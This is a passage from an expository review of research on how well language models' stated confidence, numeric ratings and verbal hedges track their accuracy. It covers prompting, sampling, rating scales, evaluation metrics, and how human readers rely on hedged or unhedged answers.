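With another prompt, the model stated a confidence for each step of its reasoning, and the software multiplied these numbers together. Five steps at 95% give 77%, so a longer solution gets a lower confidence even if each step is equally sound. Compared with ordinary reasoning, this prompt raised AUROC from 0.57 to 0.72 on questions about dates but lowered accuracy by ten percentage points. On mathematics, it raised the ECE from 0.10 to 0.22.

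Telling GPT-3.5 to be cautious made little difference to its ECE or AUROC. Xiong and colleagues began the reasoning prompt with either "You are a confident GPT" or a cautious version of that line. The model's ECE was 0.274 and its AUROC 0.568 with the confident role, compared with 0.281 and 0.595 with the cautious one. This was a small test on one old model. Zhang and colleagues have since tested other attitude cues and worked examples.

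### Sampling and aggregation

Repeated sampling improved the ranking more than any of these prompts. With the reasoning prompt, GPT-3.5's stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.564 over the five datasets. Agreement among five responses raised this to 0.730, compared with about 0.65 for a single response with several guesses. Much of the gain came from mathematics, where AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.93, while on general knowledge it rose only from 0.60 to 0.61. Xiong and colleagues also varied the responses by paraphrasing the question or adding misleading hints, such as a claim that a teacher had given a different answer. Both methods did slightly worse on average than repeating the same prompt.

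They then compared three ways of combining five GPT-4 responses, each of which listed several guesses. The first was agreement. The second weighted each answer's share of the responses by the stated confidences. The third, called Pair-Rank, ignored the stated numbers and used only the order of the guesses. It assigns each answer u a probability P(u) and chooses these probabilities to fit the observed orders as closely as possible, assuming that

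Pr(u listed before v) = P(u) / (P(u) + P(v))

If there are only two answers and one comes first in four of the five lists, it gets a confidence of 0.8.

Pair-Rank had the lowest average ECE over six datasets, at 0.069, compared with 0.120 for agreement. The average AUROC was almost the same for all three methods, between 0.669 and 0.676. Weighting by stated confidence had the highest AUROC on five datasets, but on mathematics it scored 0.41, worse than chance. Xiong and colleagues recommend Pair-Rank when the confidence value itself matters and the weighted method for detecting errors. The mathematics result is a good reason to test the weighted method on the intended task before using it.

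### Wording and model size

A prompt that works well for a large model can work poorly for a small one. In *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024) compared 17 prompts on 11 models and 10 datasets. The prompts differed in their response scale, in whether they used the phrase "confidence score" or "probability that your answer is correct", and in whether they told the model to consider the difficulty of the task and its own knowledge. Some also included one or five worked examples or asked for several guesses.

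Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters benefited most from the simplest change, asking for a probability instead of a confidence score. Including worked examples, asking for several guesses or combining prompt features made their confidence less reliable. For larger models, including GPT-4o, the best prompt combined the word "probability", the longer explanation and five examples, and lowered their average ECE to about 0.07.

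The examples paired answers with confidences of 8%, 24%, 47%, 77% and 89%, which Yang and colleagues chose to cover the range. These examples may have worked partly by showing the model that low numbers are acceptable. The smallest model, Gemma 1.1 2B, often copied a number from the examples, so the researchers discarded every response that contained one of those numbers.

Each prompt also produced its own answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect on stated confidence. But the resolution part of the Brier score, which measures how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, rose only marginally with the combined prompt. The prompt's main benefit was therefore to bring stated confidence closer to actual accuracy. GPT-4o may be an exception, since the combined prompt clearly separated the confidences of its right and wrong answers.

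Tian and colleagues had reported that stated confidence was well calibrated, while Xiong and colleagues had reported severe overconfidence. Yang and colleagues ran the plain prompts from both papers on the same models and datasets, and Tian's produced better calibration, particularly in large models. Some of this early disagreement therefore came from the prompts, but they differed in several ways at once, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

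### Rewording the question after the answer is fixed

Xia and colleagues had the model answer first, then asked for its confidence in a second prompt. This prompt had seven possible wordings, which used "probability", "confidence" or "certainty" and several response scales. They defined robustness as 1 minus the average standard deviation across wordings, and also applied this measure to token probability.

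In an early version of the paper, which covered nine models, stated confidence had an average robustness of 0.904, which means that confidence in the same answer had a standard deviation of about 10 points across wordings. GPT-4o scored 0.945 and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model scored 0.751, so small models were again more sensitive to wording. Rewording the instruction to answer, but not the request for confidence, had less effect (robustness of 0.968).

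This design rules out changed answers as the cause. But a standard deviation doesn't show whether the numbers all moved together or changed order. Correlations between the prompts give some indication of this. They were higher when only the key word or the numerical scale changed than when the model had to choose a phrase.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested newer models while keeping the answers fixed. DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered 99 TriviaQA questions and stated their confidence in each answer. In a separate call, the model then stated the probability that its answer was true. In one further call, the researchers paraphrased that question. In another, they asked for the probability that the answer was wrong and subtracted it from 1.

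Rewording the second question changed confidence by an average of 0.043 to 0.084, depending on the model and the wording. This moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8, so a system that shows answers above 0.8 and sends the rest to a person would have treated those answers differently.

It is much less certain whether the ranking changed. The paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944, while the two rewordings lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909. But DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight, so moving one wrong answer from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change AUROC by more than 0.11. Random variation could also explain some of the changes for Sonnet, which ran at its default temperature. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) repeatedly asked Claude for its confidence, and the standard deviation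 within a question averaged 0.021 on MMLU-Pro and 0.127 on GPQA. DeepSeek's checks ran at temperature 0, so the wording is more likely to explain its changes.

The same experiment shows that a second question doesn't always increase confidence. DeepSeek was well calibrated when it stated a number with its answer, with an ECE of 0.029. When it was asked for its confidence in a separate call, its average confidence was only 0.776, although 91% of its answers were right, and the ECE rose to 0.133. The answers were identical, so the ECE rose because the stated confidence changed. For Sonnet, the ECE rose only from 0.048 to 0.075, and the AUROC was slightly higher with the separate question.

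Meyer and colleagues also checked every answer that the software had graded as wrong. Four of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors were correct answers that the string match had missed. Without this check, high confidence in those four answers would have looked like overconfidence. The team dropped one more question because its reference answer was disputed.

The stated numbers ranked answers better than agreement with three further samples. When the model gave the number alongside the answer, AUROC was 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three samples repeated the error. Averaging the two signals brought no statistically reliable gain, whereas it did in the reasoning models that Del and colleagues tested. The difference may be because the stated numbers left so little room for improvement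 on these easy questions. In a test on 88 claims from biographies, confidence was also lower for false claims (0.83) than for supported ones (0.92), but only five of the claims were false.

Other recent studies found that small changes in wording had little effect. *I-CALM* (2026) reports that four paraphrased prompts left GPT-4o mini's ECE and Brier score on PopQA almost unchanged. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two nearly identical requests on 100 queries to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, and the resulting confidences correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. These results are compatible with those of Meyer and colleagues, because individual confidences can move in both directions without changing the ECE, and a correlation stays high even if every confidence rises by ten points. A developer who rewords a prompt may see the same overall calibration but should still check how many answers cross the threshold.

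### Whether confidence changes when the answer does

Confidence that never changed would have perfect robustness, so Xia and colleagues also measured whether confidence changes when the meaning of the answer does. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Sensitivity is the gap between the average difference in confidence between the largest and smallest groups and the average difference within the largest group.

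In the nine-model version, stated confidence had an average sensitivity of 0.065, compared with 0.091 for random numbers, 0.194 for token probability and 0.229 for P(True). In one example, Mistral was asked for the genre of *Amen*, a television sitcom. Its sampled answers included drama and reggae, and its stated confidence was between 0.85 and 0.95 for all of them. The later version, with 11 models and ten confidence methods, also finds that most methods are robust to rewording but respond weakly to a change of meaning.

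The measure ignores direction, so a model could score well by giving higher confidence to wrong answers than to right ones. But the low score for stated confidence fits Seo and colleagues' finding that stated confidence often depends more on the question than on the answer.

A simulation by Xia and colleagues shows why ECE and AUROC can fail to detect this problem. They gave each simulated question a random difficulty and used the chance of answering it correctly as the confidence for every answer to it. This score had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, but a sensitivity of 0. A prompt that only helped a model judge how hard a question is could therefore improve both calibration and ranking without helping to choose between two answers to the same question.

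## Which numbers models state, and whether they follow the token probabilities

When asked for a confidence from 0 to 100, models use only a few of the 101 possible whole numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six tuned models 3,136 questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems). Each reply gave an answer and a whole number for confidence.

| Model | Commonest value | Share of replies | Accuracy at that value | Overall accuracy | Share of top three values | Distinct values |
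|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 81% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 78% | 92.1% | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 76% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 72% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 79% | 88.6% | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 68% | 90.3% | 15 |

A user who sees one of these common values learns very little about whether the answer is right. Gemini stated complete certainty on two thirds of the questions, and 79% of those answers were right, compared with 78% of all its answers.

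Some of the study's other figures can't be correct. If Gemini's right and wrong answers were given a confidence of 100 about equally often, nearly half of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer tie at 100. Given the published accuracies, its AUROC could then be at most about 0.64 on each dataset, even if its other ratings were perfectly ordered, yet the paper reports an average of 0.79. Qwen3-30B's AUROC is also too high to be consistent with its other figures. The results on how well confidence separates right from wrong answers therefore need replication.

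The clustering of stated confidence on a few values is well established. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Qwen3-32B used eight confidence values to rate 872 film-review sentences, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings clustered in the same way, and both models' ratings still clustered with reasoning switched on.

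### Changing the scale

Dai and Wang then varied the two ends of the scale. In every prompt, they defined the lowest number as no confidence and the highest as absolute certainty. They converted each rating c on a scale from l to u to a confidence between 0 and 1 using (c − l) / (u − l). Across the scales that started at 0 and ended between 5 and 100, accuracy varied by less than one percentage point, so any differences came from the ratings.

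Their main measure was meta-d', which comes from research on how well people judge their own decisions. It measures the distance between confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong answers, in standard deviations. Suppose 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong answers have confidence above some threshold. On a standard bell curve, these shares correspond to 1.28 and −0.25, so meta-d' is the difference, 1.53. If the two shares were equal, meta-d' would be 0.

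Researchers usually divide meta-d' by d', which measures performance on the task, to correct for how hard the task is. Dai and Wang report this ratio, but they calculate both parts from confidence ratings, so it's unclear whether their ratio makes that correction. The table therefore shows meta-d' itself, averaged over the six models and the older Llama 3 8B, along with the average ECE of the six.

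| Scale | Possible ratings | meta-d' | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 6 | 1.34 | 0.142 |
| 0–10 | 11 | 1.45 | 0.123 |
| 0–20 | 21 | 1.59 | 0.100 |
| 0–50 | 51 | 1.49 | 0.123 |
| 0–100 | 101 | 1.51 | 0.128 |

The 0–20 scale had the highest meta-d' in all seven models, but its average was only slightly higher than that of the 0–100 scale (1.59 versus 1.51). If 40% of wrong answers exceed the confidence threshold, this difference raises the share of right answers above it from about 90% to 91%. The 0–20 scale kept its advantage in the two models that Dai and Wang also tested at higher temperatures.

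The 0–20 scale has 21 levels, the same as the number of multiples of five from 0 to 100. The models already chose those multiples for 89–97% of their 0–100 ratings, so a model that only divided its usual rating by five would have gained almost nothing. The 0–20 scale must therefore have changed which levels the models chose, and GPT-5.2's ratings on MMLU did spread over more levels.

The improvement in calibration is less certain because it depends on how the answers are binned. On MMLU, GPT-5.2's ECE fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with bins that held equal numbers of answers. Llama 4 Maverick showed the same pattern. A 0–20 scale is easy to try, but these results aren't enough to assume it will work better on a new task.

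Raising the lower end of the scale to 20 made no significant difference, but raising it to 60 lowered meta-d' in every model. GPT-5.2's fell from 1.84 to 1.38. Models gave ratings closer to 100 when they should have spread them over the new range. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's ratings spanned about 12 points on the original scale and only 3 on the shorter one.

The way meta-d' is calculated may exaggerate this loss. Dai and Wang applied thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95 after converting the ratings to a 0–1 scale. On a 60–100 scale, 0.9 corresponds to a rating of 96, so GPT-5.2's most common rating, 95, no longer counts as high confidence. Meta-d' could therefore change even if the model gave the same ratings as before. AUROC wouldn't have this problem, because the conversion keeps the ratings in order, but the paper doesn't report it for each scale.

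Irregular ranges tested the preference for round numbers more directly. On a scale from 0 to 73, multiples of five still made up 71–83% of ratings, although they are only 20% of the available numbers. On a scale from 3 to 38, they made up 58–68%, and 9–21% of replies were clearly outside the permitted range. Meta-d' fell on both scales. Even changing the upper end from 100 to 97 lowered it slightly in all six models.

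### Empty bins and tied answers

When nearly all ratings are 90, 95 or 100, most of the usual ten ECE bins are empty or almost empty, and the ECE depends on where the bin boundaries fall. For the same GPT-5.2 ratings on MMLU, Dai and Wang got an ECE of 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.095 with fifteen and 0.102 with twenty. With ten equal-count bins, it was 0.051.

Clustering also limits selective prediction, because a threshold can't separate answers with the same rating. In the film-review test, when the system rejected the least confident 23.6% of Qwen3-32B's answers, accuracy on the rest was 97.9%. A developer who needed 98% would have to use the next available threshold, which rejected 39.7%.

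Studies often summarize such results with AUARC, the area under a curve that plots accuracy against the share of answers rejected rather than against coverage. A higher AUARC is better. By convention, accuracy is 1 when the system rejects every answer. The curve has only one point per distinct rating, so the researcher must decide how to join the points.

This choice can raise the AUARC of a useless score. In the earlier ten-question example, channel A gives every answer 0.70, while channel B gives the seven right answers 0.95 and the three wrong ones 0.85. The table shows the AUARC of both channels under three rules.

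| How to treat tied answers | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Join the points with straight lines | 0.85 | 0.955 |
| Keep accuracy level until the next threshold (stepwise) | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Reject tied answers in random order | 0.70 | 0.935 |

For A, the straight line runs from 0.70 accuracy with nothing rejected to 1 with everything rejected. Rejecting half the answers would leave true accuracy at 0.70, because A gives no basis for choosing which half to reject, but the line puts it at 0.85.

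The same problem reversed a ranking in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*. The researchers ran Qwen3-32B on four datasets, which covered sentiment, question topics and product searches. These are its average scores:

| Confidence channel | AUARC, straight lines | AUARC, stepwise | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.573 |
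| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.661 |
| Stated confidence, two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.689 |
| Stated confidence, mean of four samples | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.678 |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.623 |

Sampling agreement drops from first place to last when the AUARC curves are drawn with steps instead of straight lines. Four samples allow very few distinct scores, so the straight lines span large gaps between points. Token probabilities hardly ever tie, and their AUARC doesn't change. Agreement also ranks last by AUROC, which doesn't use these curves, so the stepwise ranking is more believable here. The longer version of the paper reports the same fall from first to last for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which token probabilities were unavailable.

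The researchers call the stepwise rule correct and want it to become standard. The rule describes a system with a fixed threshold, but a system could also reject some tied answers at random, as Kim and Kang's calculation of AURC assumes. In that case, channel B does slightly better than it does under the stepwise rule. Either rule is defensible, but using straight lines treats a score as if it made distinctions that it doesn't.

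### Weighting the possible ratings

When a model writes "95", it also gives some probability to other digits, which a user normally never sees. The same researchers use these probabilities to break ties. For a two-digit rating, they calculate

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d), with both sums over the digits 0 to 9.

Suppose a model writes 95 as its confidence in an answer. The tens digit is 9 with a probability of 0.70, 8 with 0.25 and 7 with 0.05, which contributes 63 + 20 + 3.5 = 86.5. The units digit is 5 with a probability of 0.80, 0 with 0.15 and 8 with 0.05, which contributes 4 + 0 + 0.4 = 4.4. The probability-weighted confidence is 86.5 + 4.4 = 90.9.

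For the second answer, the tens digit is 9 with a probability of 0.98 and 8 with 0.02, and the units digit is 5 with 0.90 and 8 with 0.10. The tens digit contributes 89.8 and the units digit 5.3, so the weighted rating is 95.1. The answers no longer tie, and a threshold can separate them.

The formula treats the digits as independent, but the model's probabilities for the units digit depend on the tens digit it has just written. Most commercial interfaces return those probabilities only for the tens digit that actually appeared. If the first model always wrote 85 or 75 when it chose a lower tens digit, its exact average would be 91.1 instead of 90.9. The error is usually small because the tens digit affects the average much more than the units digit does.

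The method also assumes that each digit is a separate token. When a whole number is one token, a researcher can use the approach in *ConfTuner* (2025), which applies a softmax to the logits of the tokens for 0 to 100. Averaging the ratings, weighted by these probabilities, does not require assuming independence.

On the film reviews, weighting increased the number of distinct scores from 8 to 630. Reaching 98% accuracy then required rejecting 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. Over the four datasets, weighting raised stepwise AUARC from 0.713 to 0.736. Averaging four sampled ratings gave a slightly lower AUARC, 0.734, and took about four times as much compute.

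But AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE barely changed. Much of the gain in AUARC therefore probably comes from having more thresholds, rather than from better information about which answers are right. Finer thresholds are still useful to anyone who must meet an accuracy target. The method doesn't work when a provider withholds token probabilities.

### Agreement with the token probabilities

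If stated confidence were a rounded version of token probability, the two should rise and fall together across questions. Zhang and colleagues tested this on eight classification tasks with 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, and used semantic entropy instead of token probability for two further tasks with free-text answers. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 10. To calculate token probability, the researchers divided the probability of the chosen option by the total probability of all the options.

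Across individual questions, the average correlation was 0.135, so one measure accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the other.

Comparing averages can make stated confidence and token probabilities seem to agree more than they do. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between the mean confidences from the two measures across combinations of model, task and prompt. Much of this correlation arose because tuned models had higher averages on both measures than base models. The correlation was 0.26 within the base models and practically zero within the tuned models.

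The clustering of ratings partly explains their weak agreement with token probabilities on individual questions, because ratings that hardly vary can't closely track another measure. In the researchers' regression analysis, more widely spread ratings predicted a higher correlation with token probability but also a larger numerical gap between the two measures, so a wider spread doesn't make the ratings accurate. The researchers compare stated confidence to a lossy channel, which preserves some of the internal signal and discards the rest.

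Stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.287 in the tuned models and 0.191 in the base models. This difference doesn't establish that tuning causes overconfidence, because the prompts also differed. The base models' prompts contained two worked examples with confidence scores of 4 and 5 or of 5 and 6, while the tuned models' prompts contained a single score of 2 as a format example. The middling scores may have lowered the base models' ratings, which would reduce their overconfidence.

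The researchers chose these example scores after testing many alternatives on three tasks and three models. Correlation and accuracy tended to be higher when the two scores were close but not identical. Identical scores made the models' own ratings less varied, and a very high example score pushed those ratings to between 8 and 10. Correlation was one of the criteria for choosing the examples, so careless prompting is unlikely to explain the low average correlation of 0.135.

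Zhang and colleagues also put short remarks before the questions given to three models:

| Text added to the prompt | Mean stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.266 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.146 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.130 |
| Irrelevant remarks | 8.65 | 0.178 |
| Instruction to report the internal probability | 8.40 | 0.223 |

All three kinds of remark raised confidence and weakened the correlation. Irrelevant remarks, such as a claim to have discussed philosophy with a toaster, raised confidence about as much as criticism did, so some of the change may come from the extra text rather than its tone. Telling the models to match their confidence to the probabilities from their final layer had no significant effect, which suggests that they can't simply look up and report those probabilities.

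Stated confidence can be useful even when it agrees only weakly with token probabilities, since the two measures may contain different information about correctness. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* found that a model's activations just after its answer explain some of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities don't. In a small test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 nano answered each classification question 16 times. A plain vote was right 73.1% of the time, compared with 78.3% for a vote weighted by 0–10 ratings. Asking for ratings may also have changed the answers, so the weighting may not account for the whole gain.

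### Separate signals inside the model

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained two linear formulas on the activations of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families. One was trained to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly, and the other to predict the confidence it would state. Both worked, but they used nearly perpendicular directions in the activations. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04.

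This supports the idea that a model can contain a usable estimate of its accuracy without stating it. The near-zero similarity is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random directions in thousands of dimensions are also almost perpendicular. The researchers also took the two signals from different prompts. With another method, the similarity reached 0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence and fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt also asked for a solution.

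Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy estimate to adjust the activations that control stated confidence. On mathematics problems, this lowered ECE from between 0.15 and 0.36 to between 0.03 and 0.11. The method requires access to the model's activations, and they didn't test it on larger models.

### Why the numbers cluster

A preference for round numbers has the clearest experimental support, because it persists on scales where round numbers have no special meaning. Dai and Wang attribute it to how often such numbers appear in training text. They found that two models gave 92–94% of their probability to multiples of five on the 0–100 scale. This result shows the same preference in the token probabilities, before a number is chosen, but it doesn't show where the preference came from.

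A preference for round numbers also can't explain why the ratings are so high. On a scale from 0 to 9, most of Qwen3-32B's ratings on the film reviews were 8 or 9, although the only round number between the endpoints is 5. Something else must lead the models to state 95 rather than 50.

Models could have picked up both habits by imitating people, who often round their estimates and express too much confidence. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested part of this idea on models with public training data. For each question, they retrieved ten training texts similar to the question and answer, and ten similar to the request for confidence and the stated number. They estimated which texts had more influence on the stated confidence.

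In OLMo2-13B, the texts about confidence were estimated to have more influence in about 56% of the comparisons, which fits the idea that the model copies generic expressions of certainty. In OLMo2-7B, the figure was only 41%. These results are too mixed to support imitation as a general explanation. The method also estimates influence from gradient similarity and doesn't test whether the models would state different confidence if they were retrained without those texts.

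Tuning probably contributes, but it can't be the whole cause, because Zhang and colleagues found that smaller base models also gave many ratings around 8 or 10. Comparisons of base and tuned models have given conflicting results on whether tuning makes stated confidence better or worse, and the prompts often differ.

Training can determine which numbers a model states. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on trivia answers with confidence labels based on how many of ten samples were right. A first version kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, so nearly all the labels were high. The model still stated very high confidence almost every time, and its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

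A second version included the questions that the model usually got wrong, whose labels were mostly 5%. On 1,000 new questions, the model's confidence ratings still clustered, now at 5% (494 questions) and 95% (498 questions). AUROC rose to 0.774, but accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Randomly shuffled labels gave no such improvement in AUROC.

Rewarding a model for calibrated numbers may not stop the numbers it states from clustering. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three tuned models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses. They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward based on the Brier score. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC didn't improve.

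Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model produces. The expected update for a rating is proportional to its probability, so a rating that appears once in a thousand responses has almost no effect on training, even if it is the right one. The same kind of reward improved both calibration and ranking in a model that had first been fine-tuned on equal numbers of examples for each confidence level.

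## Studies of hedges and of how readers take them

Most people who use a chat system never ask it for a percentage. They judge an answer by its wording, and a hedge such as "I think" or "almost certainly" may be the only sign of how reliable it is. To test whether hedges are calibrated, researchers must first decide what number each phrase stands for.

### From a phrase to a number

Suppose a model calls 100 of its answers "likely" and 55 of them are right. If people take "likely" to mean 70%, the model is overconfident by 15 points. If the researcher instead sets "likely" to 55%, because that is how often those answers were right, the error disappears, even though the model's answers and wording are the same.

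Numerical values for hedges that are based on human readers usually come from a survey that asks people what probability each phrase suggests to them. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) points out that people differ widely in how they interpret a hedge, so an average misrepresents many of them.

A language model can also rate the phrases, which is cheaper. Tao and colleagues used Llama 4 Maverick. Its values followed the order people would expect, with "almost certain" near the top and "highly unlikely" near the bottom, but the distances between the phrases could still be wrong.

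*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a way to keep a whole distribution of values for each phrase. A model writes 20 sentences containing the phrase, based on statements nobody can verify, so raters can judge only the wording. Three small models then each score every sentence three times, giving up to 180 scores. The spread of these scores reflects disagreement among the three models, which may be quite different from disagreement among people.

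Tian and colleagues tried both human and fitted values. They asked each model to choose from a list of phrases that ran from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". The human values came from a social media survey with 123 respondents. For the fitted values, the researchers measured how often each phrase came with a right answer on four fifths of the questions, then tested those values on the remaining fifth. These are GPT-3.5's results, where AUC is again the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage:

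| Questions | ECE, survey values | ECE, fitted values | AUC, survey values | AUC, fitted values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.062 | 0.058 | 0.884 | 0.878 |
| SciQ | 0.166 | 0.064 | 0.703 | 0.674 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.306 | 0.125 | 0.503 | 0.492 |

On SciQ and TruthfulQA, fitting a value to each phrase cut the ECE by about 60% without changing what the model wrote, but it didn't make the phrases better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Across all five models and three datasets, fitting lowered the ECE in 13 of 15 cases, but it also lowered the AUC, which measures that separation, in 13. Noise may explain the lower AUC, since a phrase that appeared only once in the fitting questions got a value of 0 or 1.

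Fitted values suit software, which can look up the value for each phrase. A person who reads "likely" can't do this, so the survey values better show how far the wording would mislead that person. With survey values, phrases had a lower ECE than a single stated probability in 8 of the 15 cases, so neither format was clearly better calibrated.

### Matching the facts or matching the model

Calibration compares a hedge with how often the model is right. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) propose comparing it with the model's own uncertainty instead, a standard they call faithfulness. For a reply that makes n claims,

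faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|, with the sum over the claims.

Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim from the reply alone. The researchers had Gemini Ultra estimate it, and its estimates generally agreed with human survey data. To measure confidence, they sampled 20 more answers to the question and took the share that didn't contradict the claim. Under this rule, a more detailed answer, such as "Honolulu" instead of "Hawaii", doesn't count as a different one.

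A hedge can match a model's confidence but not its accuracy, or the reverse. Yona and colleagues imagine a model that has learned falsehoods from conspiracy channels. Suppose it gives the same answer in all 20 samples, so its confidence is 1, but only 30% of its answers to questions of this kind are right.

| Reply | Decisiveness | Gap from accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I think so, but I'm really not sure" | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
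| Plain statement | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |

The hedged reply is calibrated but misrepresents how consistently the model gives this answer. The plain statement is perfectly faithful and badly overconfident.

Yona and colleagues defend faithfulness by arguing that calibration may demand too much. A model that can't distinguish its true claims from its false ones would have to hedge them all equally, which would make the hedges useless. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, add that a faithful hedge has a clear meaning, because it shows the reader whether the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. They call the confident errors that remain "honest mistakes".

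That is a reasonable standard of honesty, but someone deciding whether to act on an answer needs to know whether it is right. In the example, the faithful reply is more dangerous. Faithful hedges help only to the extent that the answers a model gives more consistently are also more often right, which varies between models and tasks.

Yona, Geva and Matias also argue that models can in principle be faithful, because everything faithfulness requires is inside the model. A model may still be unable to put that information into words. Zhang and colleagues found that telling models to report their internal probabilities had no significant effect.

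### Scores for faithfulness

Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and three Gemini models on factual questions from PopQA and Natural Questions. A simple average of faithfulness would depend heavily on how confident each model was, because a model that never hedges gets a score equal to its average confidence. The researchers therefore sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and gave each bin equal weight. On this scale, a model that always answers decisively scores about 0.5.

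With an ordinary prompt, the models didn't hedge at all and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling them to hedge when uncertain raised Gemini Ultra's score to 0.70 on PopQA, but only to 0.59 on Natural Questions. Adding worked examples raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.58 to 0.63 on PopQA and lowered Gemini Ultra's to 0.53.

The best model's score of 0.70 is less impressive than it looks next to the paper's baseline of 0.5, which the paper gives both for models that always answer decisively and for those that hedge at random. If confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, decisiveness drawn evenly at random would score about 0.67. A model that hedged every claim at 0.5 would be off by an average of 0.25 and score 0.75, which is higher than the best model in the study.

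A rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence doesn't have this weakness, because identical hedges can't produce a correlation. Yona and colleagues found only a weak correlation even in their best cases, and this finding supports their conclusion better than the scores do. *MetaFaith* (2025), a later study of the same problem, uses a rank correlation as one of its measures.

Asking a model to hedge can also change its answer, as other prompt changes do. One model first named Harold Pinter as the screenwriter of *The Dress*, but when told to hedge, it said the screenwriter was "probably Alex van Warmerdam".

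### Why models seldom hedge

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models used "strengtheners" such as "I'm certain" or "weakeners" such as "maybe" when answering 284 MMLU questions. With a standard prompt, 5% of answers contained either kind. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised this to 16%, and explicitly asking for expressions of certainty or doubt raised it to 65%.

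Six of the nine models used strengtheners significantly more often than weakeners. Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers with weakeners. The phrases were therefore somewhat informative, but strengtheners such as "I'm certain", taken literally, overstated how often the answers were right. These figures pool all the models and prompts, so part of the difference could be due to more accurate models using more strengtheners.

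Preference tuning probably contributes to this pattern. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the version trained with RLHF did the reverse. Sampling at the maximum temperature didn't remove the preference for strengtheners, although raising the temperature had largely corrected the token probabilities of Kadavath's tuned model.

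Zhou and colleagues then used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, replies with strengtheners 0.82 and replies with weakeners −1.86. The scale is arbitrary, so only the differences matter. This reward model penalized any comment on certainty, and doubt most of all, but the drop from plain statements to strengtheners was larger than the further drop to weakeners. Training a model to maximize such scores would push it towards plain statements.

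The human preferences used to train the reward model show a much weaker effect. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the texts that people chose and in 5.02% of those they rejected. Zhou and colleagues read this as a bias against uncertainty. But hedged answers tend to be wrong more often, so annotators may have rejected some of them for being wrong.

### What readers take from the wording

Zhou and colleagues also showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities and only the opening of an AI system's reply, such as "I'm certain it's". The participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on it 89% of the time when the opening contained a strengthener, 86% when it was a plain statement and 10% when it contained a weakener. Readers thus treated an unhedged answer almost like one stated with certainty, and models leave out hedges most of the time.

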